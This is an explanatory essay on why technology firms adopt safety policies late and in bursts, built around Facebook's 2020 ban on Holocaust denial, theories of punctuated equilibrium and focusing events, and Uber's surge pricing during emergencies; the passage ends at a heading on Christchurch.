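# Why safety policy changes at technology firms arrive late and all at once

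## What a late and sudden safety policy change looks like

A safety policy change is a substantive change in what a company forbids, restricts, monitors, tests or reports in order to prevent harm. Technology companies often refuse such a change for years and then make it within days, sometimes along with several others and sometimes in the same week as a competitor. Different explanations of this timing lead to different predictions about what AI companies will do with the safeguards (rules, tests, product restrictions and procedures meant to prevent harm from a product) they have so far declined to adopt. Social media platforms have been adopting and refusing safeguards for longer than AI developers have, so their record is a good place to begin.

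### Facebook and Holocaust denial

The first documented request that Facebook remove Holocaust denial came in a letter of 24 October 2008 from the Jewish Internet Defense Force, a grassroots campaign group. *Facebook, Holocaust Denial, and Anti-Semitism 2.0*, a 2009 account from the Jerusalem policy institute JCFA that is sharply critical of the company, traces the exchange. The campaigners listed five Facebook groups, including "Holocaust is a Myth", and pointed out that Holocaust denial was a crime in thirteen countries and that Facebook's own terms of use prohibited content that broke national law. Brian Cuban, a lawyer and blogger, wrote in November about the same five groups and received a standard reply that Facebook removed groups that threatened violence or expressed hatred toward individuals, but not groups that spoke out against "countries, political entities, or ideas".

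Cuban had been trying for months to rally users while Facebook's management kept silent, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Is Facebook changing its tune on Holocaust deniers?* (2009). The technology site CNET then ran an article on the matter on 4 May 2009, and Facebook answered within a day. Its spokesman, Barry Schnitt, called Holocaust denial "repulsive and ignorant" but wrote that the company wanted Facebook "to be a place where ideas, even controversial ideas, can be discussed". However, the company had begun to block Holocaust denial in certain European countries where it was illegal, and it took down two of the five groups.

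Facebook had also just loosened its general rules. On 1 May 2009 it replaced its terms of use with a shorter document that no longer banned content that was "racially, ethnically or otherwise objectionable". This was a rollback, the weakening or removal of a safeguard already adopted. But the new document still banned "hateful" content, so the argument over the next eleven years was largely about whether Holocaust denial was hatred or only falsehood.

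Twenty-one Holocaust survivors signed a letter in July 2011 asking Facebook to stop treating Holocaust denial as free speech. The company refused in writing (World Jewish Congress, *Facebook rejects plea by Shoah survivors to remove offensive pages*, 2011). It replied that its policies did not generally stop people from making statements about history, "no matter how ignorant the statement or how awful the event".

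Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, gave the best-known defence of that position in an interview with the journalist Kara Swisher, published on 18 July 2018. Swisher asked about the conspiracy theory site Infowars, and Zuckerberg himself raised the example of Holocaust deniers. He said he found them deeply offensive, but "I don't believe that our platform should take that down", because he did not think they were "intentionally getting it wrong". *I Personally Find Holocaust Denial Deeply Offensive* (Kelleher, 2018) described the outcry and the clarification that Zuckerberg emailed the same day. He wrote that he had not meant to defend the intent of deniers, but the policy did not change. According to the longer text of the email published by Good Morning America, posts rated false by fact checkers would lose most of their distribution, and Facebook would remove a post only if it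 advocated violence or hate against a group. The Jewish Ledger reported that heads of Holocaust education organisations wrote on 7 August to ask for a meeting.

Two years later the Claims Conference, which negotiates compensation for survivors, began a campaign on Facebook. It posted one recorded message from a survivor to Zuckerberg every day from 29 July 2020, as planned in its *Mark Zuckerberg, There's No Denying It!* (2020). The 75th video went up on 11 October, and on 12 October Facebook banned the denial or distortion of the Holocaust.

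Facebook's vice president of content policy announced its ban on Holocaust denial in *Removing Holocaust Denial Content* (Bickert, 2020). She gave two reasons, a worldwide rise in antisemitism and widespread ignorance of the Holocaust among the young. She cited a survey in which almost a quarter of American adults under 40 said they thought the Holocaust was a myth or exaggerated, or were not sure. Zuckerberg wrote in a post quoted by PBS that his "own thinking has evolved" after he saw data on antisemitic violence. PBS also noted that a presidential election was three weeks away. Campaigners welcomed the decision, though not all of them warmly. Jonathan Greenblatt, head of the Anti-Defamation League, a civil rights group that fights antisemitism, complained that Jewish organisations had been asking for it "for more than a decade" (*Facebook content policy chief explains Holocaust denial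 ban*, Jewish Insider, 2020).

The dates support what Greenblatt said. The ban came 4,371 days, or almost twelve years, after the letter of 24 October 2008. It came 817 days after Zuckerberg's interview and only 75 days after the survivors' video campaign began. Someone who counted only from July 2020 would conclude that the company responds to pressure within three months.

### How a platform makes a rule

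Facebook's content rules are written by a policy team, not by the moderators who apply them. Every two weeks the team holds a meeting called the Product Policy Forum. Facebook's *Product Policy Forum Minutes* (2018) lists the other attendees as counterterrorism and safety specialists, operations staff, product managers, public policy leads, and representatives of the legal, communications and diversity teams. A topic normally comes before the forum twice, first as a "heads up" that work is starting and then as a recommendation.

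Facebook's process for changing its rules is better known than that of most companies, because it let an outsider watch. For *Setting Rules for 2.7 Billion* (Kettemann and Schulz, 2020), one of the two German legal scholars who wrote it sat in on the policy team's meetings for a week in August 2019, with interviews and video calls later that year. The pair followed fifteen rule changes in progress. Facebook checked the text for confidential information before publication and asked for no cuts. They describe a sequence that starts with signals, such as a social trend, a complaint from the review teams or a piece of research. Some signals become priorities. A coordinator takes charge of the topic and introduces it at the forum, to about thirty people at headquarters and some 75 in other offices. A working group then plans research and consults academics and campaign groups, upper management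 gives feedback, and the coordinator rehearses the proposal before the group. The forum weighs the alternatives and decides whether to adopt a new rule. If it adopts one, staff still have to settle the wording, build review tools and train moderators before the rule goes live.

A proposal can stall early, when the team decides what to work on. In late 2019 the team was testing a scoring scheme that rated each proposal on its impact and on how contested its topic was. Impact covered how severe and common the harm was and whether moderators could cope with the new rule. Contestedness covered tension between the company's principles, lack of consensus, and anything the leadership had already said about the topic. A low-impact proposal on a contested topic might end up as a revision to training materials instead of a rule.

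Kettemann and Schulz could not determine what role top executives play. Some changes start with the leadership, and Bickert took issues to Zuckerberg when she needed to, but the point at which executives stepped in varied with how political the change was. The researchers heard no one argue for or against a rule on commercial grounds, though they acknowledge this may have happened in meetings they did not attend.

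*The New Governors*, Klonick's 2018 study of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube based on interviews and internal documents, finds that government requests, media coverage and third-party groups influence how platforms revise their rules. Meta, Facebook's parent company, says it consults affected groups whenever it revises its standards. But *Networked Platform Governance* (Caplan, 2023) points out that most of these arrangements let outsiders advise without giving them power to decide. It quotes the head of the NAACP, the American civil rights organisation, who complained after a 2020 meeting with Facebook of the "same conversation from the past two years".

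This procedure takes far less than twelve years. The oldest of the fifteen changes still under way when Kettemann and Schulz began their study had started only that summer, and Bickert mentions a year of consultation before Facebook's ban on certain antisemitic stereotypes, which came shortly before the ban on Holocaust denial. In 2009, Facebook had little procedure that could have slowed a change, since a former employee told Klonick that the guidance for moderators ran to about a page. Bickert's post does not describe how Facebook arrived at the Holocaust rule. Zuckerberg personally defended the old policy and announced the new one, so Facebook was most likely waiting for him to decide.

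Executives can also skip the procedure. On 7 January 2025, Meta loosened its hate speech rules in a second rollback. The Oversight Board, a group of outside experts that reviews the company's content decisions, objected in *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* that Meta had announced the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure". Meta kept its ban on Holocaust denial, Fortune (2025) reported.

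### Delay, size of step and clustering

The phrase "late and all at once" combines three patterns that can occur separately. For example, a company can wait a decade and then make a tiny change, or make a huge change the week after someone first asks for it.

Delay is the time between the first documented request for a safeguard and its adoption. Measuring it takes two dated documents, and the choice of either date can be disputed. A German journalist had asked Facebook about a group of Holocaust deniers by September 2008, but the October letter is the better starting point because it made a request. The end date is disputable because a rule may not take full effect when it is announced. Bickert warned that enforcement "cannot happen overnight", and later in October 2020 Greenblatt could still easily find pages promoting denial. The announcement date is easier to compare across firms than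 the date on which a rule begins to work. The result also depends on whether partial concessions count as adoption. Counting the country-by-country blocking of 2009 would give a delay of about six months. Averages over many cases make companies look quicker than they are if they include only requests that were eventually granted. Keeping pending requests in the data, with the time they have waited so far, addresses this problem.

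The size of a policy change is how far a firm's rules move at once, which can be measured by comparing dated copies of the rules. Open Terms Archive, which keeps such copies, did this for Meta's January 2025 rollback. *Meta removes many hate speech protections* (Schneider, 2025) lists the sentences that Meta deleted, including every mention of offline violence, and the permissions it added. With enough changes on file, a researcher can use a statistic called kurtosis to test whether most are tiny and a few are enormous. Counting the kinds of conduct that become forbidden is more informative than counting altered words, because a short clause can prohibit a great deal. By that count, Facebook's ban of October 2020 was one step, from limiting the spread of Holocaust denial to removing it. It was also part of a larger package, since Facebook had recently tightened its rules on militias, the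 QAnon conspiracy movement and antisemitic stereotypes. Removal figures could be a third measure, but Facebook's published total for the second quarter of 2020, 22.5 million pieces of hate speech, isn't broken down by kind.

Clustering across firms means that several companies adopt the same safeguard within a short time of one another. On 14 October 2020, two days after Facebook, a Twitter spokeswoman said that Twitter would also remove posts denying the Holocaust, as Wagner (2020) reported. Clustering can be tested by fixing a window in advance, counting the adoptions inside it and comparing the count with what chance would produce. If Twitter had picked its date at random from a twelve-year span, the odds of landing within two days of Facebook's would have been roughly 1 in 900. Coincidence is therefore a poor explanation, but a case chosen because it looks striking will always seem improbable,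 so a fair test needs a full list of adoptions. A low probability also does not show that Twitter copied Facebook, since both firms may have been reacting to the same events. The textual measure misses Twitter's move because the company's written policy did not mention denial of violent events, and the spokeswoman was describing how the company interpreted its existing rules.

### Five explanations

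The Facebook case cannot settle by itself why the change came when it did. In 2020 the company faced the survivors' videos, an advertising boycott that Greenblatt helped to lead, reports of rising antisemitic violence and an approaching election, all within a few months. Five explanations are in play:

- Organisations resist change because noticing a problem and agreeing on a response are costly (the costs go by the name of friction), and so pressure builds until it breaks through in a burst.
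- A focusing event, meaning a sudden and harmful event that the public and decision makers learn of at about the same time, opens a brief opportunity for proposals that were already waiting.
- A firm gives way when campaigners, advertisers, customers, staff or lawmakers have made refusal more expensive than agreement.
- Each firm holds back until enough of its competitors have moved, and then follows quickly.
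- Most change is gradual, and the sudden cases stand out because small revisions rarely make the news.

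## The view that organisations resist change until pressure breaks through

Punctuated equilibrium is a pattern of long stability broken by short bursts of large change, and also the name of the theory that explains it. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones introduced the theory in 1993, taking the name from evolutionary biology, to explain why American policy on subjects like nuclear energy and pesticides could stay nearly the same for years and then change abruptly. They attribute the pattern to friction, which in their view both delays change and makes it larger when it comes.

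*Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions* (Jones, Sulkin and Larsen, 2003) illustrates the pattern with US Social Security, the federal pension programme. Congress passed major amendments in 1939, and calls for further reform began almost at once. Presidents Roosevelt and Truman urged it, and members of Congress introduced 54 bills in 1941 alone. Expansion would also have raised money during the war, because most of the new contributors would not retire for years. But for eleven years Congress made only two minor adjustments, adding some merchant seamen in 1943 and the survivors of dead servicemen in 1946. On 28 August 1950, Truman signed a law that raised benefits by 77% and greatly widened coverage. Real spending on the programme, which had grown by 3% in the previous fiscal year, grew by 25% in the next and by 37% in the one after that.

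Congress had noticed the problem and had plenty of proposals, but its members did not agree. A bill needed a majority in both houses and the president's signature, and Republicans had serious objections. Jones and colleagues compare the process to an earthquake. Friction holds two plates of the earth's crust together while the forces beneath keep pushing, so the plates stay almost still for a long time and then jump.

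### Attention, error and overcorrection

Jones and Baumgartner explain the mechanism more fully in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy* (2005). They start from the observation that political decision makers have too much information. Interest groups, think tanks and government agencies compete to supply it, so attention is scarce.

Decision makers tend to fix on one or two indicators and leave the rest unwatched, a habit that Jones and Baumgartner call indicator lock. A fully rational organisation would instead combine all its sources into a weighted index and adjust its policy a little whenever the index moved. Indicator lock works until something outside the watched indicators starts to matter. Policy then drifts further each year from what the full set of information would justify, until nobody can ignore the error. Decision makers scramble to take in what they had neglected, correct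 years of error at once, and often overshoot. Jones and Baumgartner cite Abu Ghraib, the American-run prison in Iraq, as one example. Officials had plenty of information about problems there but treated it as irrelevant to the occupation until photographs of abused prisoners appeared in the press.

Friction in this theory covers four kinds of cost. Cognitive costs arise because people don't know that they need to decide anything. Information costs come from finding out what they need to know, decision costs from reaching agreement, and transaction costs from carrying the agreement out. At Facebook, the working groups and the fortnightly forum count as decision costs, while building review tools and training moderators count as transaction costs.

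Facebook's handling of Holocaust denial is an uncertain example of indicator lock. Until it reversed its policy in 2020, the company judged such posts mainly by whether they threatened or attacked people, and gave little weight to the effects the falsehood itself might have. But campaigners had raised those effects for years, and Facebook had refused their requests in writing, so it had noticed the argument. Defenders of the theory can reply that a firm can notice an argument without giving it enough weight, but an outsider can't easily tell such a firm from one that has considered the argument properly and disagrees.

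### Measuring bursts with kurtosis

Researchers cannot observe friction directly, so they look for signs of it in the sizes of policy changes. They usually measure kurtosis, which is high when most changes are tiny and a few are huge. Kurtosis is the average of the fourth powers of the changes' distances from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. Because of the fourth power, very large changes affect the result far more than small ones.

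Suppose that over 100 years an organisation changes by +10 in one year, by −10 in another and not at all in the other 98. The kurtosis of its yearly changes is 50. If it had instead changed by +1 in half the years and by −1 in the other half, the kurtosis would be 1. A normal distribution (the bell curve) has a kurtosis of 3.

The normal distribution is the benchmark because of the central limit theorem. When many independent influences add up and none dominates, their sum is approximately normal, even if the individual influences are not. An organisation that responded in proportion to all its information should therefore produce changes with a kurtosis near 3. Jones and Baumgartner showed this using 10,000 random draws of each of five artificial indicators, none normally distributed. With equal weights, the sum had a kurtosis of 2.94. When they gave one indicator 80% of the weight and the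 others 5% each, as in indicator lock, the kurtosis rose to 5.65.

Jones and colleagues then calculated kurtosis for a range of American institutions. They hypothesised that the more agreement an institution requires, the more punctuated its output will be.

| What changes | Kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Budget authority (spending approved by Congress), by programme area | 85.3 |
| House hearings, by topic | 29.3 |
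| Senate hearings, by topic | 28.4 |
| Statutes, by topic | 23.8 |
| *New York Times* stories, by topic | 10.2 |
| Presidential executive orders, by topic | 9.8 |
| Dow Jones share index, daily | 7.6 |
| Presidential election results, by county | 5.9 |
| House election results, by district | 3.7 |
| Normal distribution, for comparison | 3.0 |

Every series scores above 3, and the three groups fall in the predicted order. Budgets average about 72, the steps of lawmaking about 23, and elections, markets and news coverage about 6. The order within those groups fits the prediction less well. Hearings score higher than statutes, although holding a hearing is much easier than passing a law.

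The researchers therefore tried another method, which estimates how quickly changes become rarer as they get larger. On that measure, apart from the budget, statutes have the longest tail of extreme changes, followed by executive orders, hearings and newspaper coverage. This is roughly the order the friction hypothesis requires.

The figures for statutes count how many laws Congress passed on each of 19 topics, not how much those laws changed policy. A dozen trivial health laws in one year would register as a large change, while the Social Security law of 1950 would count as a single statute. The series therefore shows that legislative activity shifts abruptly from topic to topic. The budget series comes closer to showing that policy itself changes abruptly, because it records the money committed.

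### A simulation of friction

High kurtosis is what friction should produce, but other processes might produce it too. To find out whether friction would be enough by itself, Jones and Baumgartner built a simulation with the help of their colleague James Stimson. In each period a random signal arrives, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The signal stands for all the new reasons to change policy in one direction or the other. Three settings govern what happens to it:

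- C is the threshold. Above it, the system responds in full.
- λ (lambda) is the efficiency of the system below the threshold. At λ = 1 every signal gets a full response, and at λ = 0 a signal below the threshold gets none.
- β (beta) is amplification, which scales the response up or down.

Any part of a signal that an organisation does not respond to is added to the next period's signal. A later signal in the opposite direction cancels some of this stored pressure, so an issue can also fade before the organisation acts.

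This example uses a threshold of 3, no amplification (β = 1) and four successive signals of 0.8, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.8. It follows the paper's verbal description of the carry-over, which differs slightly from the formula in the paper's footnote.

| Period | New signal | Pressure if λ = 0 | Response if λ = 0 | Pressure if λ = 0.5 | Response if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
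| 2 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.10 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 0 | 1.45 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 1.53 | 0.76 |

With λ at 0, the system does nothing for three periods, then responds to all the accumulated pressure at once in the fourth. The fourth signal is no stronger than the first, so an observer who looked for the cause only in period 4 would find nothing unusual. With λ at 0.5, half of the pressure is lost each period, and it never reaches the threshold.

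If a signal of constant strength s keeps arriving, the pressure levels off at s divided by λ. With signals of 0.8 and a threshold of 3, a burst can happen only if λ is below about 0.27. Regular, substantial concessions therefore prevent a burst, while token concessions only postpone it. Facebook made partial concessions on Holocaust denial and still ended up banning it entirely, which could be read as a sign that its λ was too low. But nobody has measured λ for a company, so one can always pick a value that fits once the outcome is known.

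Jones and Baumgartner ran the simulation for a million periods at a time. With a threshold of 3 and a λ of 0.4, the signals had a kurtosis of 3.0 and the responses 370.9. Raising the threshold increased the responses' kurtosis, and raising λ reduced it. At λ = 1 the responses' kurtosis fell back to 3 whatever the threshold, because no friction was left. The simulation shows that friction can turn a smooth flow of reasons into jerky policy, but not that it did so in any particular case.

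### From governments to firms

All of this concerns the United States government, which its founders designed to be slow. A theory based on Congress may not apply to companies, which have no second chamber to block decisions and can lose business to competitors if they delay.

*Punctuated Equilibria in the Private Sector and the Stability of Market Systems* (Epp, 2015) provides the best evidence that this view applies to private firms. Epp examined the spending of more than 1,200 firms over time and found a pattern of small changes interrupted by large ones that closely resembled the pattern in public budgets. He concluded that firms resist change, on average, no less than governments do.

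Epp attributes the resemblance to how decisions get made. In a 2018 interview for the Policy Agendas Project's *Episode 1 Dr Derek Epp on Collective Decision Making*, he pointed out that although a firm's shares may trade on a market, a small group in a boardroom sets its budget, arguing until it settles on one, much as a committee of legislators would. He had compared public and private organisations in the same line of work to address the objection that governments get harder problems. The US Postal Service and its private rivals UPS and FedEx showed about the same level of punctuation in their spending, while private universities showed more than public ones.

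Markets behave differently because a market price combines the choices of many people who decide independently, so no one has to persuade anyone else before it can move. Epp's 2015 article includes three case studies of outputs that were under deliberative control in some periods and market control in others, and punctuation was much smaller under the market. Exchange rates are one of the examples he gave in the interview. Currencies that float freely had a very different pattern of changes from those whose governments managed the rate. In *The Structure of Policy Change* (2018), Epp reports that major disruptions are "remarkably rare" in policy areas where such collective mechanisms operate. A platform's content rules are plainly under deliberative control, because a policy team sets them rather than a market.

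Epp's data describe spending, though, and safety rules differ from spending in two ways. A budget comes up for review every year, while a content rule can go unexamined until someone raises it, so rules should be more punctuated than budgets. Rules also can't be adjusted as finely. A company can raise its spending by 3%, but it can tighten its policy on Holocaust denial only in a few large steps, such as restricting such content by country or limiting its distribution, as Facebook did. A record of rule changes would therefore look somewhat jerky even in a firm with no friction.

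A more serious objection is that one person can change a rule overnight at many technology firms. Mark Zuckerberg did not need a majority to ban Holocaust denial, and in January 2025 Meta's leadership skipped the normal procedure. If friction is mainly the difficulty of reaching agreement, such firms should have little of it.

The American data partly support this. A president can issue an executive order without Congress, and executive orders have a kurtosis of 9.8, against 23.8 for statutes. Concentrated authority seems to go with smoother change, though the gap is fairly small on the alternative measure of extreme changes, and 9.8 is still more than three times the value for a normal distribution. Jones and colleagues note that a president has to pay attention to a subject before issuing an order on it, and must still deal with the agencies affected, the budget office and the Justice Department.

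Concentrating power may also increase one kind of friction. Rey, Epp and Baumgartner (2015), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Public Budgeting in Authoritarian and Democratic Brazil*, found a modest fall in the kurtosis of Brazil's budgets after the country moved from dictatorship to democracy. They attribute it to a democracy's better handling of information and wider range of priorities. A ruler who needs nobody's consent can decide more easily, but policy then depends heavily on what that ruler notices and cares about. The same reasoning fits a founder-led company such as Facebook, where the long delay over Holocaust denial probably owed more to Zuckerberg's views than to procedure. Whether that counts as friction depends partly on the definition. Under the theory, a decision maker's fixed ideas count as cognitive friction, but it is not useful to apply the term to a considered refusal, whether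 on principle or out of self-interest.

Epp's book adds the prediction that organisations with more resources for processing information change more smoothly. In the interview he gave the example of American states with part-time, thinly staffed legislatures, whose policies tend to change more abruptly. By that logic, Facebook's rules should have moved in smaller steps as its policy team grew, and perhaps they usually did. But the rollback of January 2025 shows that a large policy staff does not prevent abrupt change when executives bypass it.

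That rollback also fits poorly with another finding of Jones and colleagues, that governments tend to move suddenly into new areas of activity but withdraw from old ones more gradually, perhaps because the people who benefit from a programme defend it. Meta withdrew several protections at once. The finding may not be robust, however, since the asymmetry appears when the researchers calculate changes within each topic but largely disappears when they calculate each topic's share of the whole agenda.

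### Statistical objections

Much of the case for punctuated equilibrium rests on kurtosis, a statistic that a single extreme value can change greatly. Adding one change twenty standard deviations from the average to a thousand normally distributed changes raises the kurtosis from 3 to about 83, close to the 85.3 that Jones and colleagues report for budget authority across the entire federal budget. They acknowledge that the measure is too sensitive to extreme values, and they dropped every change of more than 1,000% before calculating it. Their figure therefore depends on that cutoff and can't be compared directly with the 370.9 from the simulation.

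Many researchers now prefer L-kurtosis, which uses the ranking of the observations instead of fourth powers and so is much less affected by a single extreme value. Workman (2024) notes that L-kurtosis allows comparisons across institutions and over time, but that there has been "ample debate" about whether it captures what the theory describes. Neither version of kurtosis can show whether long quiet periods come before the bursts, because neither takes account of the order of events, and shuffling the yearly changes at random would leave the score the same. Jones and colleagues concede that extreme changes might follow one another closely, which would mean a long spell of turmoil instead of calm broken by a burst. They looked over their data and thought this uncommon, but left the detailed case studies to others.

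A related dispute concerns power laws (also called Pareto distributions), in which extreme events are so common that the theoretical variance can be infinite. Researchers often identify a power law by plotting frequency against size on logarithmic axes, where it forms a straight line, but several other distributions look almost straight over the range that real data cover. Jones and colleagues suggest that this led others to classify many phenomena as power laws too early, and among their own series they claim a power law only for budgets. Even there the evidence is thin. For budget increases, the power law explained 99.0% of the variation in the plotted points and a less extreme exponential curve explained 98.4%. For budget cuts, the exponential curve fitted slightly better. Either curve would support the theory, which requires only that tiny and huge changes be more common than they would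 be under proportional adjustment.

*Heavy-Tailed Policy Changes* raises a deeper objection, that reading heavy tails as a sign of punctuation assumes the inputs to policy are normally distributed with constant variance. Conditions may instead be calm in some years and turbulent in others. If policy changes followed a normal distribution within each year, with a standard deviation of 1% in nine years out of ten and 5% in the tenth, the pooled changes would have a kurtosis of about 16 without any friction. Jones and colleagues accept that pooling many years and topics may have mixed different processes in this way.

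Jones and Baumgartner reply to arguments about inputs that a decision maker who combined many sources would see something close to a normal distribution, however each source was distributed. That holds only if the sources are reasonably independent and none of them dominates. News about a technology company's failures often violates both conditions, because one scandal can fill every channel at once. A better defence is that kurtosis rises consistently from elections through lawmaking to budgets, which would be odd if turbulent conditions were the whole explanation. This ranking of institutions supports the friction hypothesis but doesn't prove it, because the institutions don't all receive the same inputs.

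The simulated changes had a similar distribution to those in the real budget, but the real data had a sharper peak and fatter tails. The paper acknowledges that friction as modelled "cannot fully account for budget distributions" and suggests that the most likely reason is that the model left out feedback, in which one change makes the next more likely. In *Policy Macropunctuations*, True (2002) describes how new ways of thinking about a problem, newly mobilised groups and changes in institutions can reinforce one another until a slowly growing condition suddenly reaches the political agenda. Jones and colleagues likewise warn that imitation and bandwagons produce the same heavy tails as friction and that the two are hard to separate. High kurtosis in a record of platform rules would therefore be compatible with friction inside each firm, with firms copying one another, or with both.

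### The backlog prediction

A better test is to look at what a burst contains. The simulation has only one stream of signals, but a company faces many requests for safeguards at once, and most of them compete for the attention of the same few people. Jones and Baumgartner note that leaders usually deal with topics one at a time. If neglect has been holding the requests back, leaders should act on many of them together when they finally turn to safety. The friction view thus predicts that a burst will include rules unrelated to whatever set off the change.

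If the new rules came from a backlog, they should include old requests that nobody was still pressing, as well as more recent ones. The other explanations predict different contents. If a shocking event had merely opened a policy window, a short period in which attention, a ready proposal and a favourable mood coincide, the rules should mostly address that event. If the company were giving in to outside pressure, they should match its critics' demands at the time. The way pressure builds up in the simulation also implies that, other things being equal, a longer period of refusal should produce a larger package. A lull should then follow, because the stored pressure has gone.

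Testing this view requires a dated list of the requests that were pending before the burst of changes. Counting the rules announced during the burst isn't enough, since a company can announce ten new rules in a week without any of them having waited long. Facebook's 2020 package, for example, was only partly a backlog. The ban on Holocaust denial had been pending for twelve years. But the QAnon movement dates only from 2017, so a rule against it can't have been waiting for long, and the ban on antisemitic stereotypes had taken only a year of consultation. At least half of the package was therefore fairly new, and all of it dealt with hatred, extremism or conspiracy theories, which were already prominent subjects in the United States that year.

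## The view that shocking events open the way for change

A rival to the friction view gives a much bigger role to the incident that sets off a burst of new rules. It holds that a proposal can wait indefinitely, and that it usually takes a shock to make decision makers look at the problem while advocates have the proposal ready. On the friction view, the incident explains little, because pressure for the rules has been building for years.

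The political scientist John Kingdon set out this idea in a 1984 book about how subjects reach the agenda of the United States government. He described policymaking as three streams of activity, which DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) summarise in *During Disaster*. The problem stream consists of the problems competing for officials' attention. Officials learn about them from statistics, feedback on existing programmes and crises. The policy stream consists of proposed solutions. The politics stream covers which party is in power, what interest groups want and how officials read the national mood.

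A policy window opens when the three streams line up. Advocates then have to attach their proposal to the problem before attention moves elsewhere, so they rarely have time to design a new one. Many windows open, but most close before anyone uses them. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis add that Kingdon's framework is meant for ambiguous conditions, where people can understand the same problem in more than one way. Advocates therefore compete over what an event means as well as what to do about it.

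The streams have rough counterparts inside a company. Complaints and press reports draw attention to problems, campaigners and policy staff supply proposals, and the leadership's views take the place of the national mood. Facebook had known about both the problem of Holocaust denial and the proposal to ban it since 2008, so the politics was probably what was missing until October 2020. No single disaster came just before the ban. Bickert's reasons for it were a rise in antisemitism and a survey of young adults. These were indicators in Kingdon's sense, so a window can evidently open without a shocking event.

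### Birkland's definition and his four kinds of disaster

Kingdon used "focusing event" loosely to mean a disaster, a powerful symbol or a policymaker's personal experience. Almost any policy change has one of these in its recent past. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) set stricter conditions. The event must be sudden and fairly rare. It must cause harm or show that harm is possible, and the actual or potential harm must fall mainly on one area or community of interest. Policymakers and the public must also learn of the event at almost the same time, which gives those responsible little chance to prepare an account before their critics speak.

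Birkland calls anything that meets these conditions a *potential* focusing event, because nobody can tell in advance how much attention it will attract. The qualification keeps the theory testable. If only the events that led to change counted as focusing events, the claim that focusing events lead to change would be true by definition.

He compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States. Much of his evidence came from testimony to congressional committees. He coded what witnesses talked about and whether they supported or criticised existing policy, which let him see whether an event had changed the discussion.

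Congress discussed earthquakes and hurricanes differently, though both destroy buildings and kill people. Seismologists and engineers formed an organised community that used the hearings after an earthquake to argue for research and safer construction. Hurricanes had no comparable group of advocates, so the testimony after them dwelt on relief for the victims. Bills on oil pollution had been stuck in Congress for years when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989. The spill ended the deadlock, and the Oil Pollution Act followed in 1990. Nuclear power had organised supporters and opponents, and after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania they disagreed about whether it had shown that reactors were dangerous or that their safety systems worked.

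The contrast between earthquakes and hurricanes is the most useful part of this comparison because the damage is similar but the advocates differ. It suggests that an event leads to prevention mainly where an organised group already has a preventive measure to propose. However, four policy areas are a small sample, and they differ in other ways too. For instance, forecasters can predict hurricanes but not earthquakes.

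### Slow and long crises

Birkland's definition fits an earthquake better than a pandemic. Covid-19 spread worldwide and took weeks to reach the United States after its discovery in China, and American health officials knew about it before most of the public did. Yet it dominated Congress and the news as completely as any sudden disaster. DeLeo and colleagues, including Birkland, responded in 2021 by sorting crises according to how fast the signs of harm accumulate and how long the effects last.

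| | Lasts weeks to a couple of months | Lasts many months or years |
|---|---|---|
| **Signs of harm build up slowly** | Ebola outbreaks of the 1990s and 2000s: American policymakers paid little attention | Avian influenza: officials had time to prepare for a larger outbreak |
| **Signs of harm build up fast** | SARS in 2003: a burst of attention that soon faded, as after most natural disasters | Covid-19: several policy windows, used mostly for relief |

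A huge crisis may not produce huge reforms. Congress passed eleven laws in response to Covid-19 between March and August 2020, including a $2 trillion relief package. The laws paid for testing, supported businesses and loosened the rules of existing programmes, but they were not designed to prevent the next pandemic. DeLeo and colleagues thought that broader reform might come after the emergency. They also cite research on floods which found that a single flood seldom creates an opportunity for policy change, and that such opportunities arise more often after a place has had several floods.

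Harm on social media tends to build up slowly. Damaging posts appear every day, users see them separately, and outsiders can't easily count them. A news report about one victim or one attack can make the public aware of the accumulated harm overnight.

### Shock, indignation and exception at Uber

*Public Platforms*, by the communication scholars Ananny and Gillespie, describes the cycle that such discoveries follow at technology companies. It starts with a shock, which may be an outside event such as a storm, something egregious on the platform, or a press exposé of how the platform works. Indignation follows, and spreads if reporters or an organised group take it up. Commentators often use the incident to make an argument they had already prepared, much as Kingdon's advocates do with their proposals. The company may only have to apologise, but if critics press hard enough, it makes an exception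 to its normal practice.

The main example is surge pricing at Uber, the ride-hailing company, whose algorithm multiplies fares when demand is high. New York City shut its subway on 29 October 2012 ahead of Hurricane Sandy. Flooding kept many tunnels closed after the storm, demand for cars jumped, and Uber's fares reportedly more than doubled in many cases. Customers accused the company of price gouging, which is illegal in New York. Uber first defended the higher fares as a way to bring out more drivers, then halted them on 1 November. It also promised to pay drivers double and give up its own 20% cut, an offer that lasted a day and reportedly cost $100,000.

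The state's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, opened an investigation that also covered a smaller storm, during which fares reportedly reached eight times the normal rate. In July 2014, some twenty months after Sandy, he announced an agreement that Uber would keep its prices during an emergency below those of the three most expensive days of the previous two months. The company extended this cap to the whole United States but not to other countries. In December 2014 a gunman took hostages in Sydney, and as people fled the area Uber's fares rose to as much as four times the usual rate. After more criticism the company offered free rides and refunds, and later apologised.

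The cap was an exception, and Ananny and Gillespie argue that exceptions change little because companies largely set their terms, apply them only in special circumstances and can quietly withdraw them. They suspect that Uber chose a formula that would rarely affect its prices. Debating prices in emergencies also implies that surge pricing is acceptable the rest of the time. The word "emergency" itself needed defining, and when a blizzard threatened New York, Uber said it would apply the cap only if the state declared an emergency.

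Ananny and Gillespie also warn that public outrage may work as a "release valve", letting off frustration that could otherwise have built support for lasting regulation. Nobody has tested this, but it conflicts with the friction view. In Jones and Baumgartner's simulation, pressure that an organisation ignores carries over to the next period. Ananny and Gillespie think outrage mostly fades, because it attaches to one incident on one platform and subsides when the company responds or the press moves on. If so, a company that waits out each scandal may never have to change. Uber's case gives this some support. The outcry over Sandy produced a concession that lasted about a day, and the lasting rule came from a public official whose investigation continued after customers had calmed down.

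### Christchurch and Facebook's ban on white nationalism

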